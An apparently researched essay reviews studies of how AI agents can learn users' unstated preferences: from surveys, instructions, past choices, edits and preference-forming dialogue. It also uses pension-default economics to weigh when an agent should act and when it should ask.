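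The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). They chose "none" in 16% of cases and "the entire amount" in 15%. The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), with household tasks in between (2.09).

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how worried they were that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. After adjustment for trust, expected savings and other factors, each extra point of worry was associated with 0.077 points less desired automation (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.120). So someone who was extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all, which is under a third of the step from "a moderate amount" to "a lot". Each extra point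 of trust in the AI agent was associated with 0.473 points more desired automation, about six times the difference for a point of worry.

This result may understate how much fulfilment matters. Someone who would hate to lose a task may also report less trust in AI, so adjusting for trust could attribute part of fulfilment's effect to trust. Averaging over 45 tasks could also hide strong preferences that each person has about only one or two of them.

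The bigger limitation is that the tasks were hypothetical. Nobody handed a task to an agent, saw how well the agent did it, or spent a month without doing it themselves, and some people rated tasks they had never done. They had to predict whether they would miss doing a task, which is hard if what they value about it is tacit.

The survey results don't fully match the research on identity either. People who said a task's results affected their long-term well-being or identity wanted about as much automation as those who didn't. But the survey question combined well-being with identity and asked about the task's results, whereas the anglers cared about who had caught the fish.

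People described in their own words how they wanted AI to help. Of the usable answers, 66% included a request for assistance or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and about a quarter included both. One person wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but get approval before confirming any.

People seem to want something similar at work. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

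That gap doesn't measure the workers' bias, because the experts judged what the technology required, and a worker may have good reasons to keep a task that a machine could do, such as liking it or wanting to stay employed. Fear of losing a job can't be the whole explanation, though, since people also wanted to stay involved in unpaid tasks at home.

### The argument for keeping some effort

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that AI systems may take away effort that is good for people. They use "friction" for the difficulty someone experiences in pursuing a goal. Struggling with material helps people understand and remember it. Working for a result makes them feel competent and gives the result more meaning. Rewarding people for effort also makes them more willing to persevere. If an AI system supplies the finished product, people lose these benefits and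 may become less motivated to work without it, and so more dependent on it.

Zohar and colleagues argue only for moderate effort. They cite research in which meaning rises with effort up to a point and then falls, and they accept that AI helps when a task would otherwise be overwhelming. But an agent can't tell from this pattern how much effort is best for a particular person and task.

Some of their evidence could also support the view that valuing effort is a mistake. People demand as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text written with AI, much like the bids for crooked frogs. People also see more purpose in a pointless task when it is made harder. The added difficulty did them good if a sense of purpose is worth having for its own sake. But if its function is to help people judge which work is worth doing, the difficulty misled them, and an agent that kept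 it would be preserving a bias.

Zohar and colleagues also report that people claim to prefer ease but rate lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better. An agent that acted on the stated preference for ease might remove effort that its user would endorse on reflection. But people can admire a marathon runner's life without wanting to run, so the ratings aren't clearly a better guide to what they want for themselves.

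One objection is that washing machines and power steering save effort too, and few people want to give them up. Zohar and colleagues reply that those machines remove tedious work with little value for learning or meaning, while AI takes over intellectual and creative work and can remove nearly all the effort from it. But the research on manual labour found that some people find meaning in the kind of chore Zohar and colleagues consider tedious, so an agent can't tell from the type of task alone which effort is worth keeping.

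How much people stand to lose is also uncertain. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) see good reason to worry that relying on AI could stop people from acquiring or keeping particular skills. They are less convinced that it would erode basic cognitive abilities. Training on cognitive tasks mostly improves performance on those tasks alone, which suggests that the underlying abilities are hard to strengthen or weaken.

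Zohar and colleagues suggest that the right amount of help depends on a person's stage of life. People who have already developed their skills can use AI to save time, whereas learners need to do the whole process themselves. An agent could apply this by asking whether the user wants to learn to cook or just wants dinner. But if it withheld help from everyone on the grounds that effort is good for people, a user who dislikes cooking and doesn't want to improve would have to do more of it.

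## AI agents taught by instructions, past choices or dialogue

An agent can ask someone whether they want to learn to cook, but the answer helps only if the person knows it and can put it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't mention. The agent might have done better by checking the traveller's past trips, learning from earlier corrections or bringing up layovers before paying. Researchers have tried versions of all three with language models.

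### Written instructions and past choices

Ellis and Huang analysed the choices of 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look at their own choices while writing. The researchers gave the 13 choices to one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

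| What the agent received | Share of the person's later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the 13 choices | 73% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is small but statistically clear, and the results were similar with GPT-5.4. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder problems or the ones designed to reveal inconsistencies. Two choices from the easy problems raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. A close decision between a safe lottery and a risky one reveals much more about a person's attitude to risk.

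The instructions people wrote were also easy to match because they improved the agent's predictions by only six points over what it could guess about anyone. They averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Since the agent predicted about as well from Claude's instructions as from the choices, Ellis and Huang conclude that useful instructions exist but people struggle to write them.

Another possible reason is that Claude was summarizing what a person had done, whereas some people may have written down how they thought they ought to choose. Someone who writes "take the better average" and then chooses the safer option has given the agent a poor forecast of their choices. They might still stand by the instruction, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants stood by rules they had broken.

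The agent shown people's choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People gained most from showing their choices if those choices contained common ratio reversals or similar inconsistencies. The two agents did about equally well for people with no such inconsistencies, while the estimated gap was about seven points for people with all four that the problems could reveal. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But errors are hard to describe too, and people don't instruct an agent to repeat them.

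Participants also decided which of the two agents should choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). They chose with care, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But they had not seen either agent make a choice, and they greatly overestimated the difference between them, which averaged three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13.

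### When copying a choice copies a mistake

As in Amazon's routing contest, an agent in this experiment gets as much credit for reproducing an error as for reproducing a taste.

Suppose a user takes a sure $23 over an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $23. This is a common ratio reversal, which may be a preference or an error. Now suppose the user faces both problems again and makes the same choices. One agent has learned to copy the reversal, and another chooses the $23 option both times.

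| | Agent that copies the reversal | Agent that plays safe both times |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the user's | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Choices the user would want if they value certainty | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Choices the user would want if the second gamble was a slip | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The copying agent scores 100% whichever explanation is true. If the gamble was a slip, the agent with the lower score is the one that serves the user. (If the slip was taking the $23, a third agent that gambled both times would serve them best, and it would also match only one choice.)

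Ellis and Huang also fitted statistical models for comparison. A model based on expected utility theory, which can explain a reversal only as random error, predicted 75% of the later choices. Cumulative prospect theory, which can explain a reversal by how the person weighs probabilities, gave similar results, so predictive accuracy gave little reason to prefer either explanation. Ellis and Huang say that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices diverge, and leave such cases to future research. One way to study them would be to show people both agents' choices and ask which they would keep.

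### Deep values and shallow preferences

Even if every past choice was sound, an agent still has to work out which feature of the chosen options mattered to the user. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) imagine a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An AI healthcare assistant might learn to recommend doctors who explain treatments well, or to recommend only family doctors.

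The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Its "deep values" are principles such as justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition. Its "shallow preferences" are matters of style, such as whether an AI system addresses people formally. In the examples a model learns from, a fictional user always picks the option that combines a particular value with a particular style. For example, the user might choose avoiding harm with formal language over justice with informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether this user would choose avoiding harm with informal language or justice with formal language.

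The table shows how often each model predicted that the user would follow the value, with an ordinary prompt and two alternatives. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to reason step by step | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
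| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

The overall rate with the ordinary prompt was 30%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every extra example fitted both explanations equally well. The models could recognise the values when the researchers named them, so their difficulty seems to be inferring values that nobody has mentioned. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

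The right score is harder to determine, because someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may simply like formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that the user will follow the value. People picked the option matching the user's preferred value in 91% of trials, but they had been told that value, so this is not a human score on the same task.

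A low score also doesn't mean that a model preserves biases. The researchers base their distinction on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires that people want to have. Shallow preferences are things people simply want. A liking for trees on the way to work would probably count as shallow, but an agent should keep preferences like this. An agent that always looked for a deeper value might decide that the walker cares about exercise and send them up a hill beside a main road.

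An agent could still use the test's design. If the park route has trees and no traffic lights, the agent could offer one route with both trees and lights and another with neither. The walker's choice would help show which feature attracts them, though the agent would also have to check that they aren't wrong about how long each route takes.

### Learning from what users correct

A user's corrections can reveal a preference that their instructions left out and the agent didn't guess. Suppose someone asks an agent to keep their emails short, and the agent cuts their usual opening line about the weekend. If they type it back in, the agent can learn that they wanted short emails with a friendly opening, even if they had never thought about the opening.

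*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind for language models. The method stores short descriptions of what the user seems to like and updates them.

1. When the user wants a new text, the agent finds the most similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It combines these preferences into one description and writes a draft that fits it.
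3. The user edits the draft, and the agent measures how much they inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the user changed very little, the agent stores the description it used. If they changed more, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer.

The best versions reduced total editing over 200 rounds by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. The user can also read and correct the stored descriptions, which is harder when an agent learns by changing the model itself.

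But the user in these experiments was GPT-4, which had a list of preferences, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles, and checked every draft against that list. The researchers also ran a small trial with human editors and told them which preferences to apply. Neither test shows whether people notice that a draft lacks something they have never put into words.

If the user sends the email without noticing that the friendly opening is gone, the agent stores "short emails" as a success in the fourth step and does the same next time. The colleagues who receive the emails may notice the change before the user does.

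Even people who notice a problem may not bother to fix it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users who corrected everything they disliked with others who corrected only some of it each time. It also compared agents that imitate the edited text with agents that learn only that the edited text is better than the draft. The table shows how much a user who corrected everything still had to edit the summaries after training, as a proportion of the draft's length.

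| How the agent learned | Trained on complete edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Treating the edited text as better than the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation was almost useless after partial edits, presumably because the agent also copied whatever the user left uncorrected. Combining the two methods worked much better for summaries but did not help with emails after partial edits.

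These users still gave the agent a chance to learn everything, because each edit covered a random selection of their preferences and so every preference came up eventually. The theory behind the method makes a similar assumption. If y is the agent's draft in situation x and y* is the best possible text, the probability that the user turns one into the other must satisfy

q(y* | x, y) ≥ γ(x) > 0.

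The guarantee requires the probability to be above zero, however small. For someone who never notices that the friendly opening has gone, the probability is zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Learning from a user's edits can also preserve a bias. Someone who adds an unnecessary apology to every email may wish they could stop. An agent that tries to minimize editing will learn to write the apologies for them, and they will lose the chance to catch themselves while typing.

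Users can instead state a correction, such as "clean temporary files before finishing". Agents often fail to act on such corrections. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 29 preferences from one person's work with coding agents and tested whether six models followed them on later tasks. With no record of the corrections, the agents followed 32% of the preferences. A memory system raised this to 43%, and putting all the rules in the prompt raised it to 55%. It reached 70% when the rules came with explicit criteria and the software checked the agent's work against them.

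Checking works best when a program or another model can verify that the agent followed a preference. When Zhou and colleagues can't build a reliable check for a clear rule, they keep it as guidance, so their system enforces a rule about temporary files more strictly than a wish for the work to feel unhurried. The system removes a rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it. This protects preferences that the user has no reason to repeat, but it would also preserve a rule that the user made after one bad afternoon and then forgot.

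### Helping people form a preference

An agent that waits for corrections may act before the user knows what to ask for. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Their example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking how deep a tread they want is pointless until the agent explains that depth affects which ground they can safely walk on.

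The researchers divide a product's features into three types. People can state a preference about "search" features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can state a preference about "experience" features, and they need an explanation for "credence" features. A feature's type can differ from person to person.

In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone needed an example or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. A preference about an experience that someone can't put into words would often behave like a feature that people can judge only by experiencing it. A walker who can't say what matters in a route might recognise it if the agent described ten minutes under trees.

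Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a shopping benchmark, around this idea. Each simulated shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or high ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features they care about. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, search the catalogue and recommend five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed so far. The table shows how often shoppers picked the target.

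| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the complete list of preferences at the start, it found the target 94% of the time, so searching was not the main problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% success when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, but 28% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

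The agents asked many questions but hardly ever explained a technical feature. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm things they had already made clear. Two of the models had lower success rates in all three categories when given the shopper's past ratings. Replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones helped, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%. Newer models now exist, so these rates are probably out of date, but shoppers would still need examples and explanations from a better model.

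The same help could also steer people. The agent chooses which features to explain, and people may give less weight to the others, as Conlon's participants did after a reminder. An agent that explains tread but never mentions comfort may lead a buyer to choose sturdier boots that they dislike wearing. This could happen even if everything the agent said were true, and the buyer would still feel that the preference was their own.

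CoShop can't detect this, because the target item fixes what the shopper will want before the conversation starts. An explanation can reveal that the shopper wants deep tread, but can't persuade them to want it. The shopper's preferences also never change once formed. The *AcCoRD* benchmark has a similar limitation, because its simulated shoppers have their hidden preferences before the agent says anything. In the sweater study, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and didn't test whether people would have answered differently after a different explanation.

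To test for steering, researchers could randomly vary which features the agent explains first and check whether similar shoppers still buy similar boots. If they don't, the agent is partly choosing for them. Researchers could then ask the buyers about their choice again after a month of walking, when they have learned from wearing the boots what they didn't know when they bought them.

CoShop also treats past purchases as correct. If the real customer regretted buying the target item, an agent that steered the shopper towards something better would fail.

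### Choice engines

Some people want agents to correct users' mistakes openly. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) proposes AI "choice engines" that ask people about their situation and preferences, then recommend what to choose. He thinks they could make up for missing information and counter biases while leaving people free to ignore the advice.

One of his examples is a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers might reject it because of present bias, the tendency to underweight future costs and benefits. A choice engine could rank the available cars as good, better and best for this buyer, and still show the others. A more paternalistic engine could show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and the most paternalistic would block some choices.

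Sunstein argues for personal advice mainly because measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. He cites research in which graphic warning labels for sugary drinks affected people with self-control problems less than people without them. The average person would also have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the labels. An engine that advised only those who needed help could avoid these problems, but it would have to identify them first.

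The car example shows how hard that is. If the savings arrive evenly, at $800 a year, a buyer who cares only about money would turn the efficient car down only if they discounted the future by about 100% a year, which looks like a bias. But a buyer who discounts at 4% would also turn it down if the other car were worth at least $5,700 more to them for another reason, perhaps how it drives. Because both buyers make the same choice, an engine that treats it as present bias will recommend the efficient car to both, and the second buyer may find it hard to explain why they don't want it.

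A choice engine needs a theory of which patterns are biases before it can counter them. Sunstein partly accepts this. He grants that people may reject efficient cars because they care more about safety, looks or performance. He also says the concept of present bias depends on a judgement that someone is the same person over time and should care about their later self. Someone who saw their life as a series of different selves might not consider neglecting the future a mistake. Sunstein openly makes this judgement, and most people would probably agree with him.

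He also cites a study that offers better evidence than the choice of car alone. The official fuel economy figures for some cars turned out to be wrong, and researchers looked at how buyers responded to the correction. Buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A liking for how a car drives can't easily explain this, because the cars stayed the same and only the figures changed. Some buyers may instead have ignored or distrusted the figures. The study supports a theory about buyers in general, so an engine that applied it to one buyer would still need to find out what else that person likes about the car.

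A wrong theory does less damage when the user is free to refuse the recommendation. If the second buyer knows what they like, they can ignore it and lose only a few seconds. They are less protected when they can't name what they would miss, because "it feels wrong" is not as clear a reason as "saves $8,000."

The wording of an engine's question also affects the answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) points out that people choose differently when asked about accepting an option than when asked about rejecting it, even if everyone has to answer. It argues for AI systems that support people's own search for the truth rather than arrange their choices for them. The buyer could then test-drive both cars and ask how much the efficient one would save, without seeing either labelled as best. But such a system would still have to decide which facts to mention first.

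Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, again makes the case for choice engines, but warns that companies could use them to exploit people and that they might have biases of their own. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger is that they work. It says the traditional case for free choice is that people know best what is good for them, and that AI undermines this case by identifying what is good for them more accurately than they can. That may be true of fuel costs, but it is less clear for the feel of a car, since only the buyer may have the evidence, even if they can't describe it.

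Letting users choose their own engine would not remove the need for a theory. Sunstein suggests that people could pick a simple or a detailed version, or that the AI could start them with the one it predicts they would choose if they were informed and free of biases. To make that prediction, the AI would already need a way to identify which of their inclinations were biases.

Agents that weren't designed to correct anyone face the same problem when a user's instructions conflict with the user's past behavior. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both written instructions and past choices, and looked at the cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers think the difference may come from how the two companies train their models. If the difference extends beyond lotteries, a walker who asks to save time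 but goes through the park every morning could get a different route depending on which company's model they use.

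## Pension defaults: how to act when the two cannot be told apart

An agent still has to act when its user's instructions and habits conflict. Employers face a similar problem when they decide how much of an employee's pay goes into a pension if the employee never fills in the form. Many employees keep that default. They may dislike the trouble of changing it, or they may be making a mistake, and the employer has to choose the default without knowing which.

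One option is to set no default and make everyone choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied this for the 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. When new employees had to decide, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. Evidently, many people who would have stayed out were willing to join once they had to decide. But staying out might still have been sensible for them if deciding was more trouble than the pension was worth.

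### The apparent cost of opting out

*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies what a well-meaning employer should do under normative ambiguity, when the same behaviour may reflect either a welfare-relevant preference or a mistake. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) considers the same problem in people who stay with an old health plan or don't take up a social programme.

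In their model, u(x) is the value to an employee of contributing a share x of their pay, and x* is the contribution they like best. The employer sets a default d. The employee opts out only if

u(x*) − u(d) > γ.

Here γ is the "as-if cost" of opting out. Someone who keeps a default that is $500 worse than their ideal but leaves one that is $700 worse behaves as if opting out cost between $500 and $700. Goldin and Reck then let only part of this cost count towards the person's welfare. An employee who opts out ends up with

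u(x*) − πγ,

where π is the welfare-relevant share of the as-if cost, from 0 to 1. Different explanations of the same behaviour imply different values of π.

| Why the employee keeps the default | π |
|---|---|
| They correctly judge that changing it is too much trouble | 1 |
| They overestimate the trouble | Between 0 and 1 |
| They give future benefits only 70% of the weight they should | 0.7 |
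| They never think about it | 0 |

With some extra assumptions, an economist can estimate u and γ from the contributions people choose under different defaults. These choices can't be used to estimate π, because π affects people's welfare but not their behaviour. This is a simple example of the theorem about inferring rewards from behaviour.

### Why the best policy points in opposite directions

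Suppose a firm has three employees, whose ideal contributions are 4%, 6% and 8% of pay. Each loses $100 for every percentage point between their actual contribution and their ideal, and each behaves as if opting out cost $600. The table shows their total losses under three policies.

| Policy | Who opts out | π = 0 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 6% | Nobody | $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
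| Default of 1% | The employee who wants 8% | $800 | $860 | $1,100 | $1,400 |
| Everyone must choose | All three | $0 | $180 | $900 | $1,800 |

If π is 0, choosing costs the employees nothing that matters, and making them choose gives each of them their ideal contribution. If π is 1, employees who keep the default are right to do so, and none of them loses more than $600 under any default because they can opt out at that price. Making everyone choose imposes that maximum loss on all three. The two policies break even when π is about 0.22, meaning that about $133 of the $600 matters.

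Goldin and Reck prove a general version of this. If an employer can make everyone choose, doing so is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough. When π is high, the best policy is often the default that the fewest people leave. They prove this for cases where people's ideals cluster symmetrically around one value and are unrelated to how much people mind opting out. The ambiguity disappears if everyone has the same ideal, because the employer can make that the default and nobody has to opt out.

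### The threshold in pension data

Goldin and Reck applied the model to contribution records from an American firm. The firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay. On average, employees behaved as if opting out cost about 5% of a year's salary, or $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000.

Among ordinary defaults, from 0 to 15% of pay, 6% was best whatever the value of π. When the firm could also make everyone choose, doing so was better than the 6% default if π was below about 0.08, which means a real cost of less than $162 for an employee on the median salary. Above that, the 6% default was better. These figures come from the February 2020 manuscript of the paper, which Goldin and Reck published in 2022.

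At that employee's wage of about $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' work. Goldin and Reck doubt that choosing a contribution takes that long, so they think π is probably below the threshold. That judgement assumes time is a good measure of the trouble. Some people may dread financial decisions enough to pay much more than their hourly wage for each hour they avoid. But if the process takes two hours, they would have to value that time at about $80 an hour to reach $162.

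The default is also the safer policy. It costs employees the equivalent of 0.4 to 0.5% of their pay whatever π is, whereas making everyone choose costs them between nothing and 4.4%. Suppose an employer thinks there is an 80% chance π is 0 and a 20% chance it is 1. The expected loss from making everyone choose is then 0.88% of pay, about twice the loss from the default. So an employer who believes the reluctance is probably a mistake could still have good reason to respect it.

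Naik and Reck (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. They consider a policymaker who doesn't know which of a person's inconsistent preferences is the true one and wants to limit the damage from guessing wrong. They conclude that this policymaker should avoid extreme defaults meant to push people into choosing. It is more robust to set the default to the option the person would pick if opting out were free.

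### A more general rule

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) gets a more general result by considering what happens as the cost of opting out becomes small. If only a share π of the as-if cost is real, people whose real cost is c behave as if it were c/π, so they accept any default that is worse than their ideal by no more than c/π.

Close to a person's ideal, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. The people who keep the default have ideals spread more or less evenly around it, out to some distance t at which the loss reaches c/π. If the loss at distance s is vs², where v is a constant, the average loss among these people is

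(1/t) ∫₀ᵗ vs² ds = vt²/3,

which is a third of the largest loss. They therefore lose c/(3π) on average by keeping the default, and they save c by not opting out. Their average gain is

c − c/(3π) = c(1 − 1/(3π)),

which is positive only if π is above one third.

With a real cost of $60 and π at 0.5, people tolerate losses of up to $120 and lose $40 on average, so keeping the default leaves them $20 better off. With π at 0.2, they tolerate losses of up to $300 and lose $100 on average, so keeping it leaves them $40 worse off. The employer should therefore try to keep opt-outs low when π is 0.5 and high when it is 0.2. If employees differ in their real cost or π, the employer should give more weight to those who find opting out most costly, and negative weight to those whose π is below one third.

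Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that the rule changes if many people have exactly the same ideal, or if there are only a few options. Low opt-out rates are then better however large the bias is, because a person whose ideal is the default loses nothing by keeping it, even for a bad reason. This probably helps explain why the pension threshold was 8% and not one third, since the firm's matching payments gave many employees a reason to want exactly 6%. The costs in that firm were also substantial, although simulations suggest that the rule is a decent guide even then.

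Bernheim and Mueller Gastell assume that people have trouble carrying out a decision, such as finding the right form, and they say this whole line of research applies only to such cases. This limit matters a great deal for tacit preferences, because people who struggle to work out what they want may choose without real thought when they have to choose.

### Acting or asking

These models of defaults are about employers and policymakers, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. An agent sets a default when it acts without asking, provided the user can undo the action, and it makes the user choose when it asks first. The agent's uncertainty about one user takes the place of the employer's uncertainty about many employees.

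Let p be the probability that the user's answer would change what the agent does, L the loss this would prevent each time, and n the number of times the choice will come up. The agent should ask if

p × L × n > πγ.

Suppose the agent is about to send the walker by the road and thinks there is a 50% chance that the walker likes the park. If so, each walk by road is as bad for the walker as losing one minute. The walker also ignores questions or complains about them, as if each one were as bad as losing ten minutes.

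Asking about a single walk would prevent an expected loss of half a minute, so it is worthwhile only if π is below 0.05. For a week of ten walks, the expected loss is five minutes, and π would have to be below 0.5. For a year of 440 walks, it is 220 minutes, and the agent should ask even if the walker's whole dislike of questions is welfare-relevant. The agent can therefore often decide without knowing π, by asking about arrangements that will last and acting without asking on details that won't recur, though π still matters for choices between these extremes.

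The model also gives developers reason to be cautious about judging an agent by the share of its actions that users undo. That share may be low because the agent usually gets things right. But it may also be low because users have stopped checking, or because they assume that the agent knows best, much as some employees may take a default contribution for advice.

The formula assumes that the user gives the right answer. Goldin and Reck extend their model to employees who make bad active choices, for instance by saving too little. In the pension data, if people who chose for themselves saved about 7% too little on average, making everyone choose could not be the best policy, even with π at 0. The case for making people choose therefore depends on their overestimating the trouble of choosing while being fairly good at it. A walker who likes the park may fail the second condition by agreeing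 to save five minutes when asked and later missing the trees.

Beyond asking a single question, an agent can act as a "thought partner" that helps the user decide, as *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper's model is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme in which employees could talk to a financial adviser. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28% raised their contribution at once, 56% agreed to raise it at their next pay rise and 16% chose not to, so no single default would have matched all three choices.

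Ludwig and colleagues want such systems to bring people close to "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls that they use for what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They suggest testing for it by giving a random sample of users further information and suggestions, since people who have reached it should seldom change their minds. A stable choice would be good evidence that the person had not overlooked anything important, but weaker evidence that the preference existed before the conversation, because agents that help users form preferences can also steer them.

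### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

In Goldin and Reck's model, employees have a definite ranking of contribution rates, which the default doesn't affect. Only the cost of opting out is in doubt. Infante and colleagues argue that people may have no such ranking for an employer or an AI agent to discover.

In one experiment, students who had to choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the two figures look inconsistent. But nothing in the experiment shows which one is the mistake, so an agent that bought and sold things for these students could reasonably use either.

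Infante and colleagues develop the argument using the cafeteria example that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made famous. Customers tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently. The director wants to arrange the counter so that customers are better off by their own judgement. For Sunstein and Thaler, that means giving them what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

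Joe, an ordinary customer, chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues imagine a second person, SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings and none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle how much health should count against enjoyment. If they don't, SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe towards the food at the front and can follow it without making an error in reasoning. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

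If a fully rational person had to be able to rank any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. The director could not find out what it was, and it would barely count as Joe's. Infante and colleagues object to the idea of an "inner rational agent", someone inside Joe who already has such a ranking.

The critique still allows for plain mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. The walker who cares only about time and misjudges the road is also mistaken, because timing the two routes would show which is better for them. The critique also doesn't cast doubt on tacit preferences in general. A walker who enjoys the park has a real feeling on each walk, whether or not they can describe it. The difficulty arises when an agent goes beyond such feelings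 and tries to work out how an error-free version of the user would weigh them against everything else.

### Replies to the critique

Hausman's account of preference helps explain why he rejects this criticism. According to Infante and colleagues, he holds that a person prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher after considering everything they think relevant. On this account, preferences are more like judgements than feelings, and they can be mistaken in the same way. If Joe takes the cake because he wrongly believes it is sugar-free, someone who corrects him is applying Joe's own standard and doesn't need a theory of an agent inside him.

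This works well when there is an identifiable error. But Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked, and cake and fruit are such a pair for SuperReasoner.

The later defence based on structural rationality relies on coherence instead. Suppose Joe thinks the position of food on a counter shouldn't affect what he eats, yet he chooses by position. His attitudes conflict, which gives him a reason to change one of them, but coherence doesn't determine which. He could resolve to take the fruit every time, resolve to take the cake every time, or decide that position is a good way to settle a close call. The people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could similarly either change their choices or drop the rule they had broken.

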